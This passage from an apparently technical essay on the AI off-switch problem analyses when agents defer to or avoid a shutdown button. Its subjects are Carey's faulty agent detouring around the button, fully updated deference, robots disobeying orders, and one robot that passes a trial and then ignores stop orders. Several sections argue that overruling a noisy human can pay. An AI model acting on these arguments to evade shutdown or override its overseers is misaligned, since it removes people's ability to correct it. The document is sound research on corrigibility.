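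Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate this result by presenting it as a complete answer for any kind of irrationality. Multiplying the chance of a mistaken press by the average gain is right only if her error rate is the same for small and large gains, which isn't true under the softmax model. For Carey's faulty agent with β = 1, the product of the two averages is about 0.6, while the true expected loss from mistaken presses is 0.043, because nearly all of them happen when the gain is small.

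They represent a mistaken human as a rational one who wants to minimise her utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. It doesn't affect the numbers, because with only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as minimising utility.

### The formula for a bell-curve belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already treated one case with a noisy human in their Theorem 2. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

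Δ = σ²·E[π̇] − |μ|·Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the human does the opposite of what the robot would have done without her. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a press. The term |μ|·Pr(C) is then the action's average value times the chance of losing it, which is what the robot would expect to lose if presses came at random.

In the other term, π̇ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more. If her choices have nothing to do with U, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. If she tends to allow bad actions and stop good ones, the slope is negative and waiting never pays off. The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is about U. The term is large when she responds to something the robot doesn't know.

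The formula comes from the identity E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π̇], which holds when U is normally distributed. When μ is positive, the value of acting is μ, and subtracting it leaves σ²·E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]). E[π] is the chance that she allows the action, so 1 − E[π] is the chance of a press.

To see the two terms at work, suppose she misjudges U by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and presses when her estimate is negative. Let μ = 5 and compare two pairs:

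| | Unsure robot, steadier human | Surer robot, shakier human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's uncertainty, σ | 8 | 6 |
| Human's misjudgement, τ | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of a press | 31% | 31% |
| Average slope | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Gain from what she knows | 2.25 | 1.27 |
| Loss if presses were random | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Incentive to wait, Δ | 0.71 | −0.28 |

Both robots expect a press equally often and estimate the same value for the action, but the first waits and the second acts. They differ in how much information a press gives them, which counting presses would not reveal.

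Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how unsure a designer should make the robot. They gave the robot a noisy hint about U and let the designer choose how far it distrusts the hint. Extra distrust strengthens the incentive to wait, but the robot is most useful to its owner when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Beyond that point, it becomes worse at choosing what to propose. This loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, so designers of capable machines would give up more usefulness for the same incentive.

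A robot can also learn only so much from people's choices. Benavoli and colleagues let a robot learn a cook's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. They confirm that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also point out that comparisons alone fix the order of the recipes but not how much better one is than another. The agent in the 2/11 example needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is, since it weighs a loss of 20 against a gain of 10, and it has to take whatever the comparisons don't supply from its prior.

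### The correct agent at the button

This suggests that Carey's game should go differently for an agent with the correct reward function. Suppose the agent plays the fourth game, with the override and the free detour, and has R1, so the main task is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Suppose also that ε is 0.01 and that the human first orders a, the path through the button state.

Three orders are available at the start, so a human with θ = 1 would give this one by mistake with probability ε/3. After hearing it, the agent puts the chance of θ = 1 at about 0.33%. On the detour nobody can stop it, and it expects

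2 − 52 × 0.0033 ≈ 1.83

In the button state there are four orders. If θ = 0, the human presses by mistake with probability ε/4, or 0.25%. If θ = 1, she presses 99.25% of the time, and the loss of 50 almost disappears. The path through the button state is worth

0.9967 × 0.9975 × 2 − 0.0033 × 0.0075 × 50 ≈ 1.99

The agent goes through the button state. (Carey doesn't give this calculation, but it uses only his rewards and his error model. It assumes that a human with θ = 0 orders a. If she were equally likely to order the detour, the two values would be about 1.98 and 1.65, and the agent would make the same choice.)

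The agent expects the human's order to be right more than 99% of the time, but it still wants her to have a second chance because a press is rare whether or not the order was a slip. Either she slipped at the start and is now correcting herself, with a probability of roughly ε/3, or she meant the first order and slips now, with a probability of roughly ε/4. The first explanation is slightly more likely, so after a press the agent would put the chance of θ = 1 at 57% and value the task at about −28.

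| | Correct agent (R1) | Faulty agent (R2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press, as the agent sees it | 0.58% | 0.25% |
| Value of continuing, given a press | −28 | 28 |
| Expected loss from the button | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Path | Button state | Detour |

The two agents face the same button, detour and rate of human error, but differ in the sign of E[V | press]. For the faulty agent, a press interrupts something good, so it would give up as much as 0.07 in reward to be out of the human's reach. For the correct agent, a press probably prevents something bad, so it would give up as much as 0.16 to stay within reach.

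Carey objects that a shutdown button is for cases where the prior or the reward function is wrong. The nine agents out of ten that have the right formula have an incentive to wait, but the tenth, which is the only one that a human with θ = 1 urgently needs to stop, does not.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Even the correct agent can lose its incentive to pass the button. Suppose the human gives two orders to proceed before the agent sets off, and that her slips are independent. The agent's probability for θ = 1 falls from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 89,000. The free detour becomes worthwhile once that probability is below about 1 in 10,000, so the correct agent now goes around the button too.

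In this case the detour is good for the operator. It leaves her with a tiny chance of losing 50 and spares her a slightly larger expected loss from pressing the button by mistake. But the faulty agent also leaves by the other door, so someone watching couldn't tell which agent it was.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to using uncertainty as a safeguard. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be right. The AI starts work on the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the right function must be the second or the third. It could now aim for a compromise between those two, or shut down and leave the matter to the humans, who know which is right.

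Suppose the compromise would score 50 under either function, while the humans, who are less capable but know their goal, would score 70. Shutting down is then better. This is the off-switch argument, except that being off is worth whatever the humans achieve afterwards instead of 0.

Arbital then adds another option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, keeps studying the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursues that function. If this scored 100, less a little for the time spent learning, it would be better than shutting down. In terms of the routing condition, V rises from 50 to nearly 100 while C stays at 70, so V − C given a press goes from −20 to almost +30. This matters even before the AI has finished learning, as long as it foresees that it could.

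Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not solve this problem, because it would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI has a reason to defer only if it believes that what humans do depends on which function is right, and if that is so, it can learn the function by watching them. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the function, the AI would average over the possibilities and act like a machine with one fixed goal.

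Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap. In their game, the press is the robot's only source of information. They say that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, use them to learn what it needed and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action, so by the logic of the off-switch game the machine should announce it and let people object, unless it is certain that observing is harmless. A machine that blocked a railway line while observing, for instance, would have reason to ask. Russell also thought the objection depended on the machine being completely certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of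 zero.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop exploring without being certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and it can foresee this and protect itself beforehand. He also expected any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle eventually on goals far from human ones. Russell thought a small error would be tolerable, because a machine whose final goal was off by 0.1% could still give people 99.9% of the available utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

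The blog's author, Scott Alexander, concluded that the two disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct. That seems right. If the machine's final beliefs are accurate, its refusal to stop does people little harm, because they would only have been stopping it by mistake. Fully updated deference is dangerous when those beliefs are wrong. Carey's sign error is a small, explicit example, since learning θ does not correct it.

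### More rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game lasts one round and asking is free. Changing either feature weakens the result.

Suppose the robot has twenty days to run errands. On the first day it proposes an errand that is bad for the human, and she presses the shutdown button. In a one-day game the robot can do no better than stop, but here it has nineteen days left and knows of another errand that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a day. If it ignores the press and proposes that errand, its expected value is 0.5 × 19 = 9.5. The robot learns from the press that the first errand was bad but learns nothing about the second, so a robot without an override stays on.

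A third signal, "wait", can fix this. It means that the robot should drop its current plan but stay on. If the human switches the robot off when she could have said "wait", it can infer that none of its other plans is worth having either, so it has no reason to stay on. But she now has to judge everything the robot might do in the remaining nineteen days, instead of only the current errand.

Human error also matters more over several rounds. Suppose the robot faces the action worth +10 or −20 on two days, with the same value on both. The human errs 10% of the time, and a press cancels the action for that day only. On the first day the robot asks, as before. If she approves, the probability it gives to −20 falls from 10% to 1.2%. On the second day acting is worth 9.63 and asking is worth 8.87, so the robot acts without asking. Her 10% error rate, well within the robot's tolerance on the first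 day, is now far too high for asking to be worthwhile.

With more days to come, the robot would ask a few more times, because the answers would help it for longer, but eventually it would stop. The human is likely to make more mistakes on plans that are harder to judge, such as long plans with many branches. People could keep their error rate down by approving one small step at a time, but then they would have to answer a great many questions.

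Those questions take up the human's time and annoy her. Suppose a household robot takes a thousand small actions a day, each worth +1 except for one in a thousand that is worth −20. Asking a perfectly reliable human about one action avoids an average loss of 0.02. If the time and annoyance of each question lower her utility by 0.03, asking about everything loses 30 a day to avoid a loss of 20. A robot that maximises her utility will act without asking, and she would probably want it to. In the routing condition, the loss from asking makes k negative, because bypassing the human now avoids that loss.

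It is debatable whether such a robot is corrigible. It takes actions its operator has had no chance to stop, which counts as bypassing her in the off-switch game. But it would still stop if she told it to, and it would still ask about anything that looked seriously doubtful. This may be the best available behaviour for a robot whose estimates are accurate, but it offers no protection if the robot wrongly considers a dangerous action routine.

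### Whether the agent wants to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Neth finds that a realistic agent might not meet the theorem's conditions.

One condition is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and might reasonably want a machine that acts for them to share their caution.

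Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP, and a real machine would have to approximate. A machine that takes this into account must allow that it may draw the wrong conclusion from new information, and in some situations it then does better to avoid receiving that information. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

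Neth's other argument needs no unusual decision theory. In the hotel example, the value of booking is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Alice's answer might be misleading because she mishears the question, lies, or is wrong about what she would enjoy. If this happens with probability ε, asking her and doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking without asking is worth 40. The robot therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

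This robot meets all of Good's conditions, so it can never lose by hearing her answer, but it can lose by obeying it. At ε = 2%, hearing her and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because it would book whatever she said. Obeying her is worth 39.68. Good's theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to listen to her, but not to let her stop it. Carey's override adds the requirement to obey.

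At ε = 2% the robot gains only 0.32 by not asking, on a booking worth 40, so a modest penalty for bypassing Alice would be enough to make it ask. But that threshold depends on the robot's confidence, and for any rate of misleading answers above zero there is a prior confident enough to make it go ahead without asking. Neth worries most about permanent changes, and borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange for good. A robot confident enough in such a plan would carry it out without asking.

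Neth thinks that designing the agent to assume people never send misleading signals would make it worse at any task that depends on understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that people would therefore be unlikely to use it for important work.

A robot is not always wrong to go ahead. If its prior is sensible, an answer that contradicts a very confident belief is probably a mistake. But someone has to supply the prior. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down a correct reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think that a correct prior over reward functions is any easier to write. The prior hardly matters when the human is perfectly reliable, since the robot waits as long as it has any doubt at all, but once she can err, whether she can switch the robot off depends on the prior.

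## The view that a noisy human should sometimes be overruled

If a human would mistakenly press the shutdown button and end a useful errand, she is better off when the agent goes around the button. This is the main argument for letting a machine overrule the person in charge of it, and its conclusion can be proved under some assumptions.

### The toddler in the car

The clearest case is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, so it has little to learn from its passenger. If something went wrong with the driving, the toddler would barely understand the problem, let alone respond well to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the same argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

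Some invented numbers show how much depends on the passenger. Say that a safe arrival is worth 10 and stopping at the roadside is worth 0. On one trip in a thousand, the car has a fault that will lose 1,000 unless somebody stops it. A toddler presses the button on 30% of trips, whatever the car is doing. The left side of the routing condition is then

0.3 × (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000) ≈ 2.7

An adult presses by mistake on 0.4% of good trips and catches 95% of the faults, which gives

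0.999 × 0.004 × 10 − 0.001 × 0.95 × 1,000 ≈ −0.91

The same car, with the same chance of a fault, should keep the button from the toddler and offer it to the adult.

Milli and colleagues make a similar distinction. A self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

These cases are easy partly because everyone agrees that the child shouldn't be in charge. The car's makers can keep the button out of her reach and give it to a parent or a remote operator. The right response is harder to determine when the person at the button is in charge and her decision is a mistake only by the machine's assessment.

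### What a robot gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues study an owner who usually gives good orders. They compare a "blindly obedient" robot, which carries out every order, with a robot that treats orders as evidence about θ and takes the action that looks best. A robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what the owner ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward it earns compared with carrying out the order.

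Their main model is a repeated game, in which the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next. Each action has several features, such as speed or noise, and θ measures how much the human cares about each one. The reward is the sum of the features, weighted by θ.

By Theorem 1, the advantage is never negative if the robot has the correct model and acts on its average estimate of θ, because obeying is always one of its options.

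Blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs (Theorem 3). If she never errs, each order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. Her latest order is therefore optimal under every remaining θ, and the robot has no reason to disobey it. If she does err, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise some of her orders as mistakes.

The coffee robot can illustrate both theorems. Suppose its owner wants coffee in the same one of two rooms every day. Coffee is worth 10 to her in that room and nothing in the other. The robot starts with even odds on the two rooms, and she names the wrong one on one day in ten. An obedient robot earns 9 a day on average. A robot that learns from her orders can do no better on the first two days, because two conflicting orders leave the odds even. On the third day it goes to the room she has named more often, which is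 right 97.2% of the time, so it earns 9.72 on average. It disobeys her that day with a probability of 9%, and is right in 90% of those cases. In the long run it earns 10 a day and obeys only when she names the right room, which is on 90% of days.

The robot gains only by disobeying, since it earns the same as an obedient robot whenever the two do the same thing. It can gain more when its owner is less reliable, but her orders are then weaker evidence of which room is right. If she names the wrong room three days in ten, the robot could eventually earn 3 a day more than an obedient one, compared with 1 a day more under the more reliable owner. By the third day it has reached only 28% of that gain, compared with 72% under the more reliable owner.

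Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew θ and the features from normal distributions, and their simulated human followed the softmax model with β = 2. As the robot became less obedient, its advantage rose towards the maximum, until the robot followed only the orders that were best for the human. With more erratic humans, the advantage rose further but more slowly.

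In this setup, pressing the shutdown button is an order like any other. A robot with a correct model would therefore serve its owner better by disregarding some presses than by obeying every one.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour is almost certainly wrong somewhere. They warn that the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret".

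They tested this by giving the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with extra features that had no bearing on what the human wanted still did better than a blindly obedient robot and still approached the maximum advantage. A robot with missing features sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. It was also less obedient than it would have been with the correct model, whereas the robot with extra features was more obedient.

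A robot that lacks a relevant feature can mistake a sensible order for an error. If the coffee robot's owner sends it by the back stairs because the hall floor is wet, and the robot has no feature for wet floors, it sees only an order that makes the errand longer. Extra features give a robot more ways to make sense of orders, so it disregards fewer orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

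Sometimes a robot will disregard an order no matter how often the human repeats it. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights in θ have a positive sum, and the first is best if they have a negative sum. No θ makes the second action better than both others, so the robot never follows an order to take it. Shutdown is likewise never the best action for Carey's faulty agent, because R2 ranks stopping below continuing for both values of θ.

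The robot can also misjudge how noisy the human is. This doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the θ that makes her orders most probable and ignoring the prior. In the softmax model, the probability of an order depends only on the ratio θ/β, so if the robot's value for β is twice the true one, its estimate of θ also doubles. This doubles every estimated reward, which doesn't change which action is best.

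The Bayesian robot of Theorem 1 has no such protection, because β determines how much an order counts against the prior. Suppose the coffee robot starts with a 10% probability that the kitchen is the right room, the right room is worth 2 more than the wrong one, and the owner orders "kitchen". With β = 1, the robot expects her to name the right room 88% of the time, so it raises the kitchen's probability to 45% and still goes to the pantry. With β = 0.5, it expects her to be right 98% of the time, raises the kitchen's probability to 86% and obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot goes to the kitchen in both cases.

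This protection covers the amount of noise but not the kind. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know which kind of irrationality a simulated person has with robots that always assume the softmax model. Wrongly assuming softmax harmed the robots' estimates of the reward far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a better, more distant one. A robot that assumes softmax noise concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

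*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs small biases in human behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the estimated reward. It also identifies conditions, which Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. Under those conditions, better models of people would make it safer to overrule them, but somebody has to know that the conditions hold.

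### A trial period

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot test its model before it overrules anyone. The robot always obeys during an initial "burn-in" period, which lasts ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence.

A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features nearly always agrees with a single order, because it can usually find a θ that makes the order best. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that features are missing, and the robot then stays obedient permanently. If it agrees with nearly all the orders, it starts to act on its own estimate. For example, a robot with only one feature and ten actions to choose from can explain only orders for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. An order for any of the other eight suggests that its model is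 missing features.

In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the full set did equally well either way. More generally, Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should combine obedience with its own judgement, and obey blindly less often over time.

The test would catch the sign error in Carey's main game if the human could give several trial orders beforehand. A human with θ = 1 would keep ordering the safe action, which R2 never ranks first, so the faulty agent would fail the test and stay obedient. But this works only if the trial includes such people, and Carey's game has no trial period.

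Carey gives a counterexample in which a robot with a flawed model passes the test. In each round, the human chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. The robot's model treats them as a single action, a, and whenever the robot decides for itself to do a, it does a⁻. During the trial, the robot follows her orders and does a⁺ every time. It records that she always ordered a, as it predicted. It therefore gets a perfect score, takes over and does a⁻ from then on.

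If a⁺ is worth 1 and a⁻ is worth −1, the human gains 10 in a ten-round trial, then loses 1 in every later round, which wipes out the gain after ten more rounds. Carey adds that a⁺ could be shutting down, in which case the robot would pass the trial and then permanently ignore instructions to stop.

The test misses this fault because the robot sorts both orders and predictions into its own categories before the test compares them. A missing feature leaves the actions distinct, so the human's choices among them can still look odd. But when two actions share a category, the record doesn't show which one she chose. An outside observer who watched the robot's actions instead of checking its predictions would notice the change as soon as the trial ended.

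### A human who sees less than the agent

A human who reasons perfectly can also be wrong to press the button if she lacks information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the agent want the same thing but each sees only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, an agent writes code to delete some files on a woman's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either "legacy" or "modern", and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

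| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops the agent. On version 2.0, the code is worth 2 on average, so she lets the agent run it. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average. With modern code the agent still asks, and the human stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the two can do.

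The human would have stopped legacy code on version 1.0, where it was worth 3. Given what she could see, pressing the button would have been perfectly rational. With legacy code, the agent expects her to press half the time and knows that each press would lose 3. The left side of the routing condition is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, even though the human never slips. With modern code, the left side is 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5, so the agent asks her.

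If she knows the agent's policy, she can also infer from being asked that the code is modern. Pressing the button on version 1.0 is then certain to prevent a loss of 5.

The agent can fix this by telling her which code it has written. It can then always ask, and she will allow the code in exactly the two cases where the payoff is positive, which raises the average payoff to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an agent that can pass on everything it has seen can always defer without loss. Conversely, if the human can tell the agent everything she has seen, the agent never needs to ask.

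Between these extremes, giving the human better information doesn't reliably make an agent defer more. In a variant of the example, version 1 comes as 1.0 and 1.1. If the human sees only the first digit, the agent's best plan is always to ask. If she sees the full number, its best plan is to run one type of code without asking and to ask only about the other. This blocks only the combination that loses 5, which raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33, and the agent defers half as often.

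More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can lower deference. The longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an agent that can find itself in three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, its best plan is always to ask. With two possible messages, it can do well by asking only in the rare situations, telling the human which one it is in, and acting unasked in the common one. With three messages, it can always ask again. (With the payoffs given there, the middle plan only ties with one in which the agent always asks. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie in its favour.)

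Restricting what the human can say may also reduce deference. In another example, the agent defers to the human 40% of the time when she can first send it one of two messages, but only 20% of the time when she can't. Without a message, it switches itself off the other 80% of the time, so less deference here doesn't mean that the agent avoids shutdown.

When an agent in these games bypasses the human, it does so to raise her payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown for this reason can still be worrying, because the payoff function may leave out part of what she wants.

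In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) responds to their results by giving the agent a separate reward for waiting that outweighs anything it could gain from its task. The agent therefore waits regardless of what each side knows or how imperfect the human is. In the file example, such an agent would bring her 1 instead of 1.75 if it couldn't describe the code, and 2 if it could. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still leave her worse off on average, or benefit her while resisting shutdown.

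### Guide dogs and detours

People already value some disobedience from helpers who can see dangers they can't. A guide dog may refuse to step into a road when its handler hasn't noticed a car. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), Hornig and Mirsky model this with a leader who can see which actions reach the goal and a follower who can also see which ones are harmful. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful order and loses one for refusing a harmless order. If a safe path exists, they reach the goal when both play optimally.

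The model allows what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal. The follower can stay there for ever, collecting points for refusing harmful orders while the leader makes no progress.

When a guide dog refuses to go forward, it leaves things as they were. If it is wrong about the car, its handler loses some time and can give the order again. An agent that avoids its shutdown button continues with its plan, so if it is wrong, the harm happens before anyone can stop it. The guide dog example is therefore a good argument for letting machines refuse to proceed, but a much weaker one for letting them refuse to stop.

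Some writers also place conditions on machine disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that disobedience should be appropriate to the agent's level of autonomy. Collins (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argues that a machine that refuses an order must be able to justify the refusal. Collins adds that operators should be able to reject some refusals, because machines are sometimes wrong. Carey's faulty agent takes a detour instead of refusing an order to stop, so its operator has no refusal to reject.

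### The same calculation, right and wrong

*The Veto Variable* (2026) says that an agent has less incentive to defer when the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. Both make the routing condition favour avoiding the shutdown button, but only the human's irrationality gives the agent a good reason to avoid it.

The agent described earlier has the correct reward function but is certain, because of a programming mistake, that θ = 0. It takes the detour to gain 0.005, and a human with θ = 1 loses 50. A second agent that is equally certain, but correct, also takes the detour. This spares its human an average loss of 0.005 if she slips as often as the agent expects.

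Neither agent can tell which of the two it is by checking its work, because both have the same reward function, beliefs and model of human error, and both do the same calculations. They differ only in whether the belief is true, and neither gives any weight to the possibility that it is false.

The detour benefits people on average only if fewer than about one in 10,000 agents this certain is wrong. The toddler's car is different, because the child's presses catch faults only by luck and obeying them loses 2.7 a trip. In cases between these two, the argument for overruling people is only as good as the designer's estimate of how often the machine is wrong, and that estimate can't come from the machine's own confidence. Milli and colleagues would like robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but they say it is critical that robots err on the side of obedience until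 then.

Records of how often people press the button would help distinguish the two agents, since a human with θ = 0 would almost never press it and one with θ = 1 would almost always press it. But both agents take the detour, so neither human gets the chance to press it.

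## The view that shutdown should be compensated

Carey's faulty agent avoids the shutdown button because a press would take away a task it values at 28 and give it nothing in return. If its designers gave it a reward of 28 whenever it stopped, it would still have the wrong reward function and still expect the human to make occasional mistakes, but those mistakes would no longer reduce its reward, so it would have no reason to stay out of her reach.

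In the routing condition, q·E[V − C | press] > k, this proposal changes only C, the value the agent places on being shut down. If C is 0 and the task has positive value, the left side is positive, so the agent will give up some reward to avoid the button. If C is greater than V, the left side is negative, and the agent will give up some reward to be near the button. If C equals V, the left side is 0 whatever the chance of a press, so the agent takes the detour only if k is negative, meaning that the detour earns more reward than the direct route even without the risk of shutdown.

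### How much to pay

Soares and colleagues prove that if a fixed compensation for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up reward to make a button press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will give up reward to make a press more likely. When the action that loses reward rules out a press altogether, their inequality for low compensation reduces to the routing condition.

The coffee robot avoids both errors across a wide range of compensation C. From the hall, its errand is worth 9, and the person there presses the button by mistake 0.4% of the time. The back stairs take one extra move, which lowers the reward by 1, so the robot would use them only if 0.004 × (9 − C) were above 1, which requires C to be below −241. If the robot could also use one move to press the button itself, it would do so only if C were above about 10. Between those values, it walks through the hall and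 leaves the button alone.

The range narrows as the agent loses less reward by interfering. If it loses nothing by taking the stairs or pressing the button, only C = 9 works. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent can influence the button without loss. In Thorstad's account, the theorem has a matching second half, which states that an agent that prefers what it expects with the button pressed will reliably press it.

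The right compensation also changes over time. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to protect itself. A setback would give it a reason to get itself switched off. If the coffee robot's compensation were fixed at 9 and it found the kitchen door jammed one morning, trying the door would be worth −1 and being switched off in the hall would still be worth 9, so it would prefer to be switched off.

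### A flat reward for stopping

In Figure 5, Carey tests the crudest form of compensation, a reward of 100 for the shutdown action under both R1 and R2. The game is otherwise the one with the free detour, and the human's own reward for shutdown is still 0. The agent can take the shutdown action in the button state without waiting for an order, and nothing else in the game is worth more than 54. Every agent, sound or faulty, therefore goes to the button state and shuts itself down. The human gets 0 whatever she does, which is better than −1.05 but no better than having no machine.

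A smaller flat reward for shutdown doesn't help. A sound agent can never earn more than 2 by working, so any shutdown reward above 2 makes it stop before it has done anything. With a shutdown reward of 2 or less, the faulty agent loses about 26 or more on average from a mistaken press, so it still takes the detour. No single reward works for both agents, and a designer can't choose a different one for each without knowing which agent is faulty.

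Hudson found the same attraction in a trained agent. The agent earned reward for picking fruit, ripe or unripe, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it leave unripe fruit alone. When Hudson added a large reward for receiving updates, the agent often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went after supervised fruit to be updated.

### Paying what the agent expects to lose

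In his last two games, Carey sets the reward for stopping equal to what the agent would get by continuing from the button state. This is 2 − 52θ under R1 and 2 + 52θ under R2. In Figure 6 the detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, so the agent goes through the button state and a human with θ = 1 can stop it. In Figure 7 the detour raises the reward by 0.01, and the faulty agent avoids the button again. Carey considers this case just as realistic, because an agent might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources.

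Across these games and the earlier ones, agents break all four requirements for corrigibility:

| AIES figure | Reward for stopping | Reward for the detour | Faulty agent when θ = 1 | Human's best average | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No detour | Ignores the press | −1.05 | Shut down when told |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Avoids the button | −1.05 | Don't prevent a press; make only sub-agents that obey shutdown |
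| 5 | 100 | 0 | Shuts itself down | 0 | Don't press your own button |
| 6 | Same as continuing | −0.01 | Stops when told | 0.9 to 1.45 | None |
| 7 | Same as continuing | 0.01 | Avoids the button | −1.05 | Don't prevent a press; make only sub-agents that obey shutdown |

(Carey gives the broken requirements and the 0.9. The other averages follow from his rewards if the real human makes no mistakes.)

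Figure 6 has a range because the agent gets the same reward in the button state whether it carries on or shuts itself down. If the human follows Carey's policy of ordering the safe action and then pressing the button, she gets 0.9 whichever option the agent chooses. She can get 1.45 only if the agent carries on when she wants it to.

Compensation has an advantage over a penalty for avoiding the button. The compensation, C, is calculated from the agent's own estimate of V, so an error in the reward function affects V and C equally and cancels out. Without compensation, a faulty term of 5,200θ would make the agent accept a penalty of up to about 6.5 to avoid the button. With exact compensation, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to deter it, whatever the size of the error. The agent's estimate of how often people press the button, q, doesn't matter either, because it is multiplied by V − C, which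 is zero.

Compensation doesn't have to be exact as long as the detour reduces the agent's reward. In Figure 6, the faulty agent would still go through the button state if the compensation fell short by up to 4, since 0.0025 × 4 = 0.01. Slightly too little compensation is even better than the exact amount, because it gives the agent a reason to carry on until someone stops it, and the human can then count on 1.45. Slightly too much makes any agent that reaches the button state shut itself down there, so the human can get no more than 0.9. But the margin depends on q. If the faulty agent had accurate records and knew that the human presses half the time, it would tolerate a shortfall of only 0.02.

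Compensation also removes the sound agent's reason to stay within the human's reach. Without compensation, an agent with R1 would give up as much as 0.16 to stay within reach, because a press would probably save it from a loss of 50. With compensation, the agent values stopping when θ = 1 at −50, the same as carrying on, so a press saves it nothing. In Figure 7 the sound agent therefore also prefers the detour, which is better by 0.01, and a human who gave the wrong first order can't correct it.

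### Utility indifference

Carey calls his version a very naive reading of utility indifference, an earlier technique. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An ordinary AI would disable the detonator first. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to disarm them, since that would only complicate its plan.

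Let u be the AI's original utility function, U₁ its average utility if the explosives go off, and U₀ its average utility if they don't. Armstrong leaves u alone in the worlds where nothing explodes. In the others he replaces it with

v = u − U₁ + U₀

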